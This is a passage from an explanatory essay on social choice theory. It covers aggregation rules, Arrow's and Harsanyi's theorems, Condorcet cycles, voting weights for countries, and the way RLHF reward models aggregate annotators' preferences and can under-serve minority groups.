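To choose the weight, researchers need to know how much of the variation within countries is noise, so they have to survey at least a small sample twice. They also need enough respondents in each group to estimate its average. The answers must mean the same thing in every group, because partial pooling doesn't correct for differences between countries in how people use the response scale.

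The weight on a person's own answer doesn't have to be exact. In the 12/48/40 survey, any weight between 0.09 and 1 gives a smaller error than either the country average or the person's answer alone. But the best weight may differ between people. If well-informed people give more consistent answers, as some of the evidence on political attitudes suggests, their own answers should get more weight.

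The method's main drawback is that it makes people with unusual values look more typical than they are. Duarte answered 8 on divorce, and partial pooling puts him at about 6.6, which is too close to his compatriots if 8 is his settled view. Pooling does this to everyone who differs from their group, so the estimates vary too little. Their variance within each country is about 26 points, compared with 48 for people's stable values and 88 for their raw answers. National averages stay the same, but a count of people with extreme views would be too low if it used the pooled estimates and too high if it used the raw answers.

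## Rules that count every person alike

Even if everyone had said exactly what they want, someone would still have to choose an aggregation rule to turn the answers into one decision. An anonymous rule ignores who gave which answer, so the same set of answers produces the same decision whether people disagree mainly with their neighbours or mainly with foreigners. The share of variation that lies between groups affects only which groups the losers belong to.

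### Two villages

In a hypothetical example, 100 people must agree on how many extra days a year their shops will close for religious festivals. Sixty want 0 days and forty want 10, so the mean is 4. The median, the middle answer when the answers are sorted, is 0. Majority rule also gives 0, because 60 people will vote for it against any other number.

Sixty of these people live in an upper village and forty in a lower one. At first, 36 people in the upper village want 0 days and 24 want 10, while in the lower village 24 want 0 and 16 want 10. The proportions are the same in both villages, so none of the variance lies between them. Then the 24 people in the upper village who want 10 days swap homes with the 24 in the lower village who want 0. Each village is now unanimous, and all of the variance lies between them.

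An anonymous rule gives the same result when people swap places, so the 24 swaps can't change the decision. The mean is still 4, and the median and majority choice are still 0. The same is true for every anonymous rule and any two arrangements with the same number of people holding each view, because swaps can always turn one arrangement into the other.

The swaps do change who bears the losses. The table shows the average gap, in days, between the decision and what people in each village wanted.

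| Decision and arrangement | Upper village | Lower village |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days, opinions mixed | 4 | 4 |
| 0 days, villages unanimous | 0 | 10 |
| 4 days, opinions mixed | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 days, villages unanimous | 4 | 6 |

Losses matter more when the same people lose repeatedly. Suppose the 100 people vote on ten questions, and each vote splits 60 to 40. If opinions on the ten questions are unrelated, the average person loses four votes, and each person's chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 10,000. If the lower village is on the losing side every time, 40 people lose all ten. Majority rule gives the same ten decisions in both cases.

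The argument takes people's answers as given. In practice, a village that always loses may stop accepting the results, and civil wars were more common in countries where values and ethnicity overlapped more. That could be a reason to choose a different rule, but an anonymous rule can't respond to the overlap because it ignores who gave each answer.

### Mean, median, majority and sum

The gap between 0 and 4 days shows that the choice between anonymous rules can matter a great deal. A fourth rule, the utilitarian sum, adds up how much each option benefits or harms everyone and picks the option with the highest total. The four rules differ in how they respond to extreme answers, strong feelings and lies.

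**Outliers.** If one of the forty asked for 310 days instead of 10, the mean would rise from 4 to 7, while the median and the majority choice would stay at 0. A fixed scale limits this effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person out of 100 can move the mean by at most 0.1. The median's stability also has a drawback. The median would still be 0 if 49 people wanted 10 days but would jump to 10 if 51 did, while the mean would only rise from 4.9 to 5.1.

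**Intensity.** Suppose each closed day takes 1 unit of well-being from each of the sixty and gives 2 units to each of the forty. Each day then adds 80 units and subtracts 60, so the utilitarian sum is highest with all 10 days closed. If each of the forty gained only 1 unit, the sum would be highest with none closed. Majority rule gives 0 in both cases. The mean and the median don't measure intensity either, since someone can ask for 10 days without caring much about the answer.

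The sum can also favour either the mean or the median, depending on how each person's loss grows with the gap between the decision and what they wanted. If the loss equals the gap, the total is 400 for 0 days and 480 for 4 days, and the median always gives the smallest total. If the loss is the square of the gap, the totals are 4,000 and 2,400, and the mean always gives the smallest total. The choice between mean and median therefore depends partly on whether we judge one large disappointment to be worse than several small ones.

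When a rule takes the mean, people can gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose the forty really want 6 days. Honest answers give a mean of 2.4, but if all forty claim to want 10, the mean rises to 4, which is closer to what they want. The same lie doesn't move the median. Someone above the median can shift it only by reporting a number below it, which would move it down, away from what they want. This protection depends on everyone preferring results closer to their own ideal. Under the utilitarian sum, people can gain by exaggerating how much they care.

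A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a better result by lying. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) looks for strategyproof ways to combine people's preferences about how an AI system should decide many separate cases. One is to hold a vote on each case, which makes exaggeration pointless because a vote records only which side someone is on, not how strongly they feel. Another is random dictatorship, which means picking one person by lottery and doing what they want. In the villages, a lottery that gave everyone an equal chance would lead to 0 days 60% of the time and 10 days 40% of the time. The average result is 4 days, the same as the mean, but nobody has a reason to exaggerate. The drawback is that most people would oppose the decision whenever the lottery led to 10 days.

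A voting rule can resist lying by voters without giving up much well-being. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) tested 54 voting rules on simulated elections, some of them based on survey data. The Hare rule was among the most resistant. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes. Most of the rules were about equally good at picking the option with the highest total utility.

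### Harsanyi, Arrow and comparing people

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the sum in 1955. It starts from the expected-utility axioms, which are conditions for consistent choice under risk. Anyone who meets them chooses as if they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and picked the gamble with the highest average utility. Harsanyi assumed that both individual and social preferences meet these conditions, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. As Wojtowicz and colleagues explain, society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

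Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights. If we double all of Inês's utilities, they still describe the same choices, but her influence on the sum doubles. To count everyone alike, we have to put their utilities on a common scale, and we can't work out that scale from choices alone. Setting everyone's best option at 1 and their worst at 0 would give a common scale, but it would treat someone who barely cares the same as someone who is desperate.

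Critics also question whether society should meet the axioms. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected that they give no reason to prefer a fair lottery to an outright choice. If two patients would benefit equally from one kidney, the sum of benefits is the same whether a doctor picks one outright or tosses a coin, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer.

Other anonymous rules favour equality. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both options have the same total utility, but Nash welfare, which multiplies utilities instead of adding them, favours the equal option, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. However, the rule gives the same result whether the worse-off half are scattered or all live in one village.

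Kenneth Arrow, another economist, assumed that we can't compare people's utilities at all and know only how each person ranks the options. Arrow looked for a rule that turns these rankings into a consistent group ranking and meets four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
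- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four when there are at least three options. Majority rule fails the first condition. Suppose Inês, Duarte and Kadri rank three political priorities:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inês | Order | Prices | Free speech |
| Duarte | Prices | Free speech | Order |
| Kadri | Free speech | Order | Prices |

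Order beats prices, prices beat free speech, and free speech beats order, each by two votes to one. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's is circular. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and according to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), Arrow's theorem is formally a generalisation of it.

The Borda count avoids cycles by giving up the third condition. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to their second choice and 0 to their last. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example in which 60% of voters rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. Per 100 voters, A gets 120 points, B 140 and C 40, so B wins. If C dropped out, A would beat B by 60 to 40.

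Barbaro and Kurella suggest that C's position may indicate how strong voters' preferences are. The minority place C between B and A, which may mean that they care more about the difference between A and B than the majority do. But a ranking can't confirm this, and the result depends on C being on the ballot.

If we can compare different people's utilities, Harsanyi's sum of them meets close counterparts of all four of Arrow's conditions. This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which covers only rules based on rankings. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify how to compare the utilities.

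### When majorities go round in circles

Cycles can't occur if people disagree along a single line and everyone prefers options closer to their own position. The median voter's favorite option then beats every other option head to head. Against any option to its right, it gets the votes of the median voter and everyone to the left, who together are a majority. The same reasoning applies to options on its left. *Map of Elections* (2024) notes that when an odd number of voters have preferences like these, there is always a majority winner of this kind.

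A second dimension removes the guarantee. If the villagers also had to decide how much tax to raise for the festivals, usually no combination of days and tax would beat all the others. Barbaro and Kurella explain that with several dimensions, a guaranteed winner requires an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern of opinion. Without it, cycles can extend across all the options, which gives power to whoever decides the order of voting. When Inês, Duarte and Kadri vote, a chair who wants free speech to win can hold the vote between order and prices first. Order wins that vote and then loses to free speech.

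The result of majority rule, including a cycle, depends only on how many people hold each ranking. Three communities of equal size, each holding one of these three rankings, would produce the same cycle as three neighbours.

To estimate how common cycles could be, theorists often assume that every voter picks a ranking at random. With three options and a very large electorate, a majority winner then exists 91.23% of the time, according to *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020), and there is a cycle the other 8.8% of the time. With ten options, there is no majority winner 49% of the time. These figures depend on what "random" means. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) treats every possible division of the voters among the rankings as equally likely, and finds cycles among three options one time in sixteen, or about 6%.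 *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that cycles also become much more likely when all the head-to-head contests are nearly tied.

Real elections produce far fewer cycles. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which 424,413 people rated parties or candidates. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. Only one election, Peru's 2011 presidential election, had a cycle at the top, and that cycle disappeared after a correction for under-represented voters. Five of the 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

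Parties in the middle of the left-right scale were much less likely than those on either side to come last in people's rankings. This approximate order is enough to prevent most cycles, even though people's ratings had two or three underlying dimensions in 83% of the elections. In the Dutch election of 2017, about 80% of respondents ranked three of the main parties in a way that fits a single line. The contests between these parties were close, yet only about 5% of respondents had the one ranking that could easily have created a cycle.

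Actual ballots also usually produce a majority winner. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) found one in 536 of 538 ranked elections in the United States, 1,056 of 1,070 in Scotland and all 328 in Australia. One exception was a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, where Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 and Worlobah beat Arab by 15.

Votes on less familiar choices produce a majority winner less often. Only 73.62% of 22,309 online polls, most of them small, had one. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), which also covers sports results and other rankings, reports a majority winner in 86% of its datasets' "elections", but in only 37% of those that ranked cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, at least one option tied with a rival but lost to none, so not every case without a majority winner was a cycle.

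Elections probably produce few cycles because parties and candidates compete along divisions that voters already know. A worldwide vote on which values should come first might have many more options and fewer familiar divisions among them, so the election results are only weak evidence that such a vote would avoid cycles.

### Why samples need to cross borders

Group shares matter even for an anonymous rule when we can't ask everyone. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* examines how often the majority in a sample matches the majority in the population. This depends on both the sample's size and how researchers choose it.

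Suppose we want the world average in the 12/48/40 survey and interview 1,000 people in one randomly chosen country. The other 88 points of variance average out almost completely, but the 12 points between countries don't, because everyone in the sample shares the same national departure:

variance of the estimate = 12 / number of countries + 88 / number of people

For one country and 1,000 people, this gives a variance of 12.09. Eight people drawn at random from the whole world would give 100 / 8, or 12.5, so the 1,000 interviews are only about as informative as those eight. Interviewing everyone in the country would hardly help, since the variance can't fall below 12.

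The table compares four ways to choose 1,000 people. It assumes that countries are equally large and that there are very many of them.

| Sample of 1,000 people | Typical error | Equivalent number of people drawn from the whole world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 country, 1,000 people | 3.5 points | 8 |
| 10 countries, 100 people each | 1.1 points | 78 |
| 50 countries, 20 people each | 0.6 points | 305 |
| People drawn from the whole world | 0.3 points | 1,000 |

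The problem is worse on subjects where countries differ more. In the World Values Survey, the country share averages 31% for questions on sexuality. At that share, 1,000 people from one country represent the world about as well as three people drawn from all over it. For questions on science and technology, where the share averages 9%, they represent it about as well as 11 people would.

Errors of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose a policy goes ahead if the world average is above the midpoint of the scale, and the true average is two points above it. If country averages follow a bell curve, a sample from one random country will give the wrong answer about 28% of the time. A worldwide sample of the same size would almost never do so.

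### Learning one score from many people's comparisons

Developers of AI chatbots combine people's judgements on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. The annotators are a small sample of the people the chatbot will serve, so the sampling problem arises here too.

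The choices also measure preferences between responses, which aren't the same as values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues' *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

The usual method assumes that the chance of an annotator choosing response a over response b depends on the difference between their scores:

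chance of choosing a = 1 / (1 + e^(score of b − score of a))

This formula, the Bradley–Terry model, treats disagreement as mistakes by people who all have the same preferences. But real annotators want different things, and the reward model doesn't take into account who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the scores then rank responses by their Borda count, which in this setting is a response's average chance of beating the others. Training adjusts each score until the response's predicted win rate matches its real one, so a higher win rate always means a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each response any score.

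In Barbaro and Kurella's example, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. If those annotators all falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Developers can also change the winner, even by accident, through their choice of responses to compare. If they left out C, for example, A would score highest.

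Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses that are broadly acceptable over those with strong support from a narrower majority. This can produce sensible compromises or bland responses. They also report a worse failure in reward models that must score every response from the same limited set of features. Such a model can rank response A below response B even when every annotator prefers A.

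Comparisons record little about how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of well-being if the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it gives a net gain of 120 units per 100 users, but 80% of users prefer the response without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The Borda count matches average utility if individual utilities are spread around the average in the same way for every response. In this example they aren't, because a minority of users care far more than the rest.

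No method can fully solve this problem with comparisons alone. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio, the distortion: the best average utility that was possible, divided by the average utility that people actually get. The distortion depends on β, which measures how consistently people choose the response they like better. If each person makes only one comparison, even the best method has a worst-case distortion of at least:

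(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When β is 1, someone comparing a perfect response with a worthless one picks the perfect one 73% of the time, and the minimum is 1.08. When β is 5, they pick it 99% of the time, but the minimum rises to 2.5, so people may get only 40% of the best possible average. More consistent choices make the worst case worse because people make more mistakes when they care less, so mistakes help show how strong a preference is. If nobody makes any, a mild preference looks the same as a strong one.

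Gölz and colleagues found that, for large β, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice this minimum. It can be far higher when developers require the chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour. Nash learning, an alternative, reaches the minimum. It looks for a random mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, rather than giving each response a score. For Inês, Duarte and Kadri, it would choose each priority a third of the time. These distortions are worst cases over all possible populations, so typical losses may be much smaller.

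Asking each annotator for more comparisons would also help. Halpern and colleagues point out that if everyone makes only one, an indifferent population gives the same 50–50 result as one split between two passionate camps. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, and developers could then use rules that favour equality, such as Nash welfare.

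Some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same response. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) imagine two equally common types of user. Each user gets a utility of 1 from their own type's favourite response and 0 from the other type's. Any single response, or any fixed mixture, gives an average utility of 1/2, while a system that knows each user's type can give everyone a utility of 1.

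Brodkey and colleagues tested a method of this kind on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group would have got 28% more utility from the single mixture of coffees that suited it best. The gap fell to 8% when the method could serve different coffees to different groups. But if knowing someone's group doesn't help predict what they like, the worst case is no better than with one mixture for everyone.

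The two villages are similar. With each setting its own closing days by majority vote, everyone would get what they wanted if each village was unanimous. If opinions were mixed within each village, both would choose 0 days, and the same 40 people would still lose.

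## Rules that count groups

When each village sets its own closing days, people swapping homes between villages can change the result, because it can change the majority in each village. The same is true of other rules that give groups votes, vetoes or guarantees. Their results depend on how opinion varies between groups as well as within them, so the variance shares can matter, though they never do under an anonymous rule.

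### How many votes a country should have

Suppose every country sends one representative to a world council, who casts all of the country's votes for whatever most of its citizens want. If each country had one vote, a citizen of a small country would have far more influence than a citizen of a large one. In 1946, amid discussions about how to design the United Nations, the geneticist Lionel Penrose argued that votes in proportion to population would give citizens of large countries too much influence.

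*Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) explains that Penrose measured a person's voting power by the chance that their vote changes the outcome if everyone else votes at random. With N voters, this chance is about 0.8/√N, or 1 in 1,250 in a country of 1 million people and 1 in 12,500 in a country of 100 million. A citizen of the larger country therefore has a tenth as much influence at home, although the population is 100 times as large. To make up for this, the larger country needs ten times as much power in the council, which usually means about ten times as many votes. Penrose's rule therefore gives each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population.

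If a million people each toss a coin, the typical gap between heads and tails is about 1,000, and with 100 million people it is only about 10,000. Similarly, when citizens' opinions are independent, a larger country tends to be more evenly split in percentage terms. The majority its representative speaks for therefore outnumbers the minority by less than the country's population suggests.

*On the Weights of Nations* (Barberà and Jackson, 2006) uses this surplus to find the weights that give people the highest total well-being. If 62% of a country favours a proposal and 38% opposes it, the surplus is 24% of the population. The best weight for a country is its expected surplus when its representative votes yes. In the paper's example, two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Each citizen gains 1 if the council decides their way and loses 1 if it doesn't. With votes in proportion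 to population, the third country decides everything, and the expected total is 1.5. With one vote per country, it rises to 1.75. Weighting by population gives a lower total because the three citizens often disagree with each other, and two of them can then outvote everyone else.

All this assumes that compatriots' opinions are independent. To see what happens when they aren't, code each citizen's preference as +1 or −1, with both equally likely, and let r be the correlation between two citizens of the same country. The country's net preference is the sum over its N citizens. Each citizen adds 1 to the variance of that sum, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of citizens adds r:

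variance of net preference = N + N(N − 1) × r

typical net preference = N × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

When r is zero, the second line reduces to √N, which is Penrose's rule. When r is above zero and N is large, the term (1 − r)/N is close to zero, so the line is approximately N × √r, which is proportional to population. The table shows how quickly this happens as N grows.

| Correlation between compatriots | Typical net preference, 1 million people | Typical net preference, 100 million people | Ratio |
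|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.00000001 | 1,005 | 14,100 | 14 |
| 0.000001 | 1,414 | 100,500 | 71 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| 0.12 | 346,000 | 34.6 million | 100 |

The two terms under the square root are equal when N = (1 − r)/r. That is about 7 people when r is 0.12, the country share in the 12/48/40 survey, and 99 people when r is 0.01. Every country is far larger than that, so it seems votes should be proportional to population even when the country share is very small.

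The square-root rule can still hold if r shrinks as countries grow. Barberà and Jackson model each country as a set of blocks, such as farmers or union members. People in the same block always agree, and different blocks are independent. If every block in every country has a million members, a larger country has more blocks, so two of its citizens are less likely to belong to the same one. The best weights then grow roughly with the square root of population. If every country instead has the same number of blocks, the best weights are proportional to population.

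Barberà and Jackson compared these weights with two plans for the Council of the European Union, where governments vote on EU laws. Weights based on blocks of a million people explained 96% of the variation in the number of votes the Nice Treaty of 2000 gave each country, while population alone explained 81%. The other plan, proposed in 2003, used population directly. The comparison shows what the negotiators would have had to believe for their plans to be efficient, but it doesn't measure European opinion. Barberà and Jackson thought the truth probably lay between the two block models, since the smallest countries surely have fewer blocks than the largest but more than one.

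They also assume that opinions in different countries are independent. If French and Polish farmers want the same subsidy, the French vote is evidence of what Poles want, and the best rule may be much more complicated than a set of weights.

### Evidence from elections

Election results can show whether r shrinks as places grow. If large places consisted of many independent blocks, their elections would be closer in percentage terms, and a state with 100 times as many voters would typically have a winning margin one tenth as large. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this by fitting a curve in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power. Penrose's rule requires a power of −0.5, and allocating votes in proportion to population requires a power of 0.

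For American states in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting power was −0.16. The powers for American state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections were also closer to 0 than to −0.5. Overall, the results fit a power of about −0.1, so fair weights would grow as population to the power of 0.9. A country with 100 times as many people as another would get 63 times as many votes, compared with 100 times under proportional weights and 10 times under square-root weights. Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend such an odd formula and conclude that proportional votes are basically fair.

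They trace the failure of Penrose's rule to swings of opinion, such as those after a recession or a scandal, which move many voters in the same direction. To check this, they removed the national swing from each presidential election and assigned the country's congressional districts at random to imaginary states. The best-fitting power became −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's rule requires. So the rule works for states made of randomly chosen districts, which real states are not. The elections studied were contests between parties or candidates in America and Europe, and votes on moral questions elsewhere might follow another pattern.

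Defenders of Penrose's rule reply that a constitution should ignore how people happen to vote and treat every combination of votes as equally likely, out of respect for each voter's freedom to choose. Gelman and colleagues answer that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, for example by letting neighbours tend to agree. Kirsch's *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* also traces the rule to the assumption that voters are independent, and studies two models that drop it.

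Many decisions have more than two possible answers, such as how high to set a subsidy. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012) models the possible answers as points on a line. Each representative wants what their country's median voter wants, and the council settles on the position that no other position can beat. The aim is to find voting weights that give every citizen the same chance of determining the result. If all citizens' positions are independent and follow the same distribution, the weights should again be proportional to the square root of population.

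But adding a shared national departure quickly changes the answer. For normally distributed opinions, the variance of a country's median is approximately:

(1.57 × variance within the country) / N + variance between countries

Only the first part depends on population. In a country of a million people, the second part is larger as soon as the variance between countries exceeds about 0.00016% of the variance within them. In the 12/48/40 survey, the variance between countries is 14% of the variance within them (12/88). In simulations with the populations of the 27 EU members at the time, Kurz and colleagues found that very small differences between countries were enough to stop the square root from being the best choice. In the published version, *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017), they call the square-root result "fragile" for this reason.

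Giving groups proportional votes is still different from counting people. If 51% of a country supports a proposal, its representative casts every vote in favour, and the views of the other 49% aren't counted. In the 2000 American presidential election, Al Gore won more votes from citizens, but George W. Bush won the Electoral College, in which nearly every state gives all its votes to one candidate. Power can also change abruptly as weights change. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, two countries have one block of citizens each and a third has five. The best weights make all three equally powerful, but if the third country grows to seven blocks, the best weights let it decide every vote.

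### Letting each group decide for itself

A council makes one decision for everyone, but if Portugal and Estonia can have different divorce laws, each can follow its own average. In the four-person example, a shared law would be set at 6 and separate laws at 5 and 7.

| Person | Wants | Gap under one law | Gap under separate laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inês (Portugal) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Duarte (Portugal) | 8 | 2 | 3 |
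| Kadri (Estonia) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Jaan (Estonia) | 10 | 4 | 3 |

Separate laws reduce the average squared gap from 10 to 9, a 10% fall that equals the between-country share, but they help only Inês and Jaan. Duarte and Kadri, who each differ from their own country's average in the direction of the other country's, were better off under one law. If we measure loss by the gap itself rather than its square, the average stays at 3, and separate laws only spread the losses more evenly.

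In the 12/48/40 survey, if a single worldwide decision is set at the human average, the average squared loss on people's stable values is 0.60 of the total variance. If each country follows its own average instead, the loss falls by a fifth, to 0.48. The rest comes from disagreement between people in the same country, which no national decision can remove.

Letting each country decide separately helps more on subjects where countries differ more. If noise is 40% of the variance, separate national decisions would cut the loss by about half on questions of sexuality, but by only 15% on science and technology. Letting ethnic groups within countries decide separately would cut the loss by about 2% on average, since those groups account for only 1.2% of the measured variance.

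Personal choice could remove far more of the loss, because each person could follow their own values instead of a group average. This works for decisions such as what to eat or whether to pray. It doesn't work for a tax rate, and it works badly for a festival, which loses its point if everyone celebrates on a different day. Separate national decisions have the same limit. Two countries can have different divorce laws but not different amounts of pollution in a river they share.

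People also belong to several groups at once. A Portuguese Catholic farmer could follow the Portuguese, the Catholics or the farmers, and the three may want different things. An AI chatbot that adapts its responses to each user's groups has the same problem. Brodkey and colleagues point out that ten groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, so treating each combination as a separate group could leave very little data on most of them. Their method instead keeps a mixture of responses for each group, combines the mixtures for all the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after the user compares two responses. With enough data, it can meet the same worst-case guarantee for every one of these groups at once. Adding groups only slightly increases the amount of data it needs, but small groups increase it a lot because few of the people sampled belong to them.

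### Maximin, vetoes and bargaining

When one decision has to apply to everyone, a rule can still give each group some protection. Maximin picks the option under which the worst-off group does best. A veto lets any group block a change. Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the option with the highest product of the groups' gains, each measured against having no agreement.

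In the earlier example of two unanimous villages, the 60 people in the upper village want no extra closing days and the 40 in the lower one want 10. Each village is also a voting district, so it can veto a change or claim a guarantee. An official then redraws the border so that it runs through both villages. Nobody has moved or changed their mind, but each new district now has the same mix of opinion, with 60% wanting no extra days and 40% wanting 10.

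| Rule | Days, border between the villages | Days, border through the villages |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 100 people | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin over districts | 5 | 0 |
| Veto for each district, starting from 10 days | 10 | 0 |
| Nash bargaining between districts | 5 | 0 |
| Product of all 100 people's gains | 4 | 4 |

Maximin here minimizes the larger of the two districts' average gaps between the decision and what their people want. When the border runs between the villages, the upper village's gap is the number of closed days and the lower village's is 10 minus that number, so maximin gives 5 days. When the border runs through the villages, every extra day raises the average gap in both districts, so maximin gives 0. The two rules that count only people give the same answer in both columns.

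A district's size hardly affects the result under maximin. If five of the people who want 10 days form their own district and the other 95 people form another, the answer is still 5 days, because five people with a district get the same guarantee as 40. But if the 40 are spread evenly over both districts, maximin gives them nothing. The two districts count as equally well off, although 40 people are as far as possible from what they want.

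The effect of the veto depends on the starting point as well as on the border. The table assumes that the shops already close for 10 days, so the lower village can block any cut. If they started from 0 days, the upper village could block any increase. Vetoes make most sense when an unwanted change does much more harm than a wanted change does good. Barberà and Jackson find that if change hurts an opponent g times as much as it helps a supporter, the best rule requires a fraction g/(g + 1) of the weighted votes. This fraction is half when g is 1 and two-thirds when g is 2, and it approaches unanimity as g grows. The Nice Treaty required 73.9% of the votes, which would be right if g were about 3.

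Nash bargaining depends on what happens if the talks fail. The table assumes that failure would be as bad for each side as getting the opposite of what it wants. If people in the upper village could manage better than that without a deal, and scored failure at 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the bargain would fall from 5 days to 3. The rule therefore rewards any bargaining advantage a group already has, whether it came from good planning or from conquest.

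Polis, an online platform for large public discussions, uses a related idea called group-aware consensus. Participants vote on short statements, and an algorithm groups people who voted alike. Polis then scores each statement by multiplying together the estimated share of each group that agrees with it. Suppose 90% of a group of 60 people and 10% of a group of 40 agree with a statement. It has 58 supporters but scores only 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. A statement that 55% of each group agrees with has 55 supporters but ranks higher, with a score of 0.30. If both groups had the same mix of people, 58% of each would agree with the first statement, which would then score 0.34 and rank above the second.

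Polis groups people by how they vote, so no official can change the result by moving a border. Like the camps that Sorensen and colleagues found, the groups may not match any nationality or religion. The result still depends on who takes part and on how many groups the algorithm looks for.

### Minorities in averaged models

Interest in group guarantees comes partly from evidence about what happens to minorities without them. In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed turning each Moral Machine user's choices into a list of weights, such as how much it matters that a character is young or is crossing legally. A self-driving car would then follow the average of everyone's lists. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied this proposal in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, using a population split into a majority and a minority, with all members of each group agreeing with one another.

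"Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?" studies a self-driving car that decides moral dilemmas by averaging the weights people give to each feature of a case. It shows that a minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases even if everyone reports their weights honestly. With two features, each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the car follows the average arrow, weighted by group size. Suppose the minority is 25% of the population and the cases are spread evenly over all directions. If the arrows are at right angles, the groups disagree about half of all cases, and the minority wins about 20% of those. If the angle is 150 degrees, they disagree about five-sixths of cases, and the minority wins only about 9% of those. The minority wins a smaller share at the wider angle because the majority's arrow cancels more of the minority's.

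Strategic reporting makes things worse for the minority. The majority can always report weights that cancel the minority's influence, so that the average matches what the majority really wants. Sometimes the two groups keep adjusting their reports without ever settling, but whenever they do settle, the majority wins every disputed case. Taking the median of each weight separately removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every case even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship gives the minority exactly its share, but it chooses the car's ethics by lottery.

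Feffer and colleagues assume perfect agreement within groups to simplify the mathematics, and think that the problems persist without this assumption. But averaging is an anonymous rule, meaning that its result doesn't depend on who holds which view. If the 25% who hold the minority view were spread evenly over all countries and religions, averaging would still under-represent their opinion, though no community would lose most of its disputes.

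Reward models, which score an AI system's responses, can fail minorities in a similar way. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained a single reward model on the choices of two groups of annotators simulated by a language model. When the groups were the same size, it predicted both groups' choices about equally well. When one group was ten times as large as the other, the model's accuracy was worse than chance for the smaller group, at 42%, and 72% for the larger.

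Maximin over groups trains a chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is doing worst. To find the groups, the method starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best explains their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats. In one test, a single reward model was trained on two groups in a ratio of ten to one. By the minority's standards, the resulting chatbot's answers beat the original model's 45% of the time, compared with 60% under maximin. By the majority's standards, the figures were 55% and 57.5%. Each test used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain much of any one gap, but the minority gained in all three pairs of groups tested.

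These groups may have been unusually easy to satisfy at the same time. In a smaller experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the majority wanted film reviews to be positive and the minority wanted them to be short. A short positive review suits both groups, whereas no number of closing days suits both villages.

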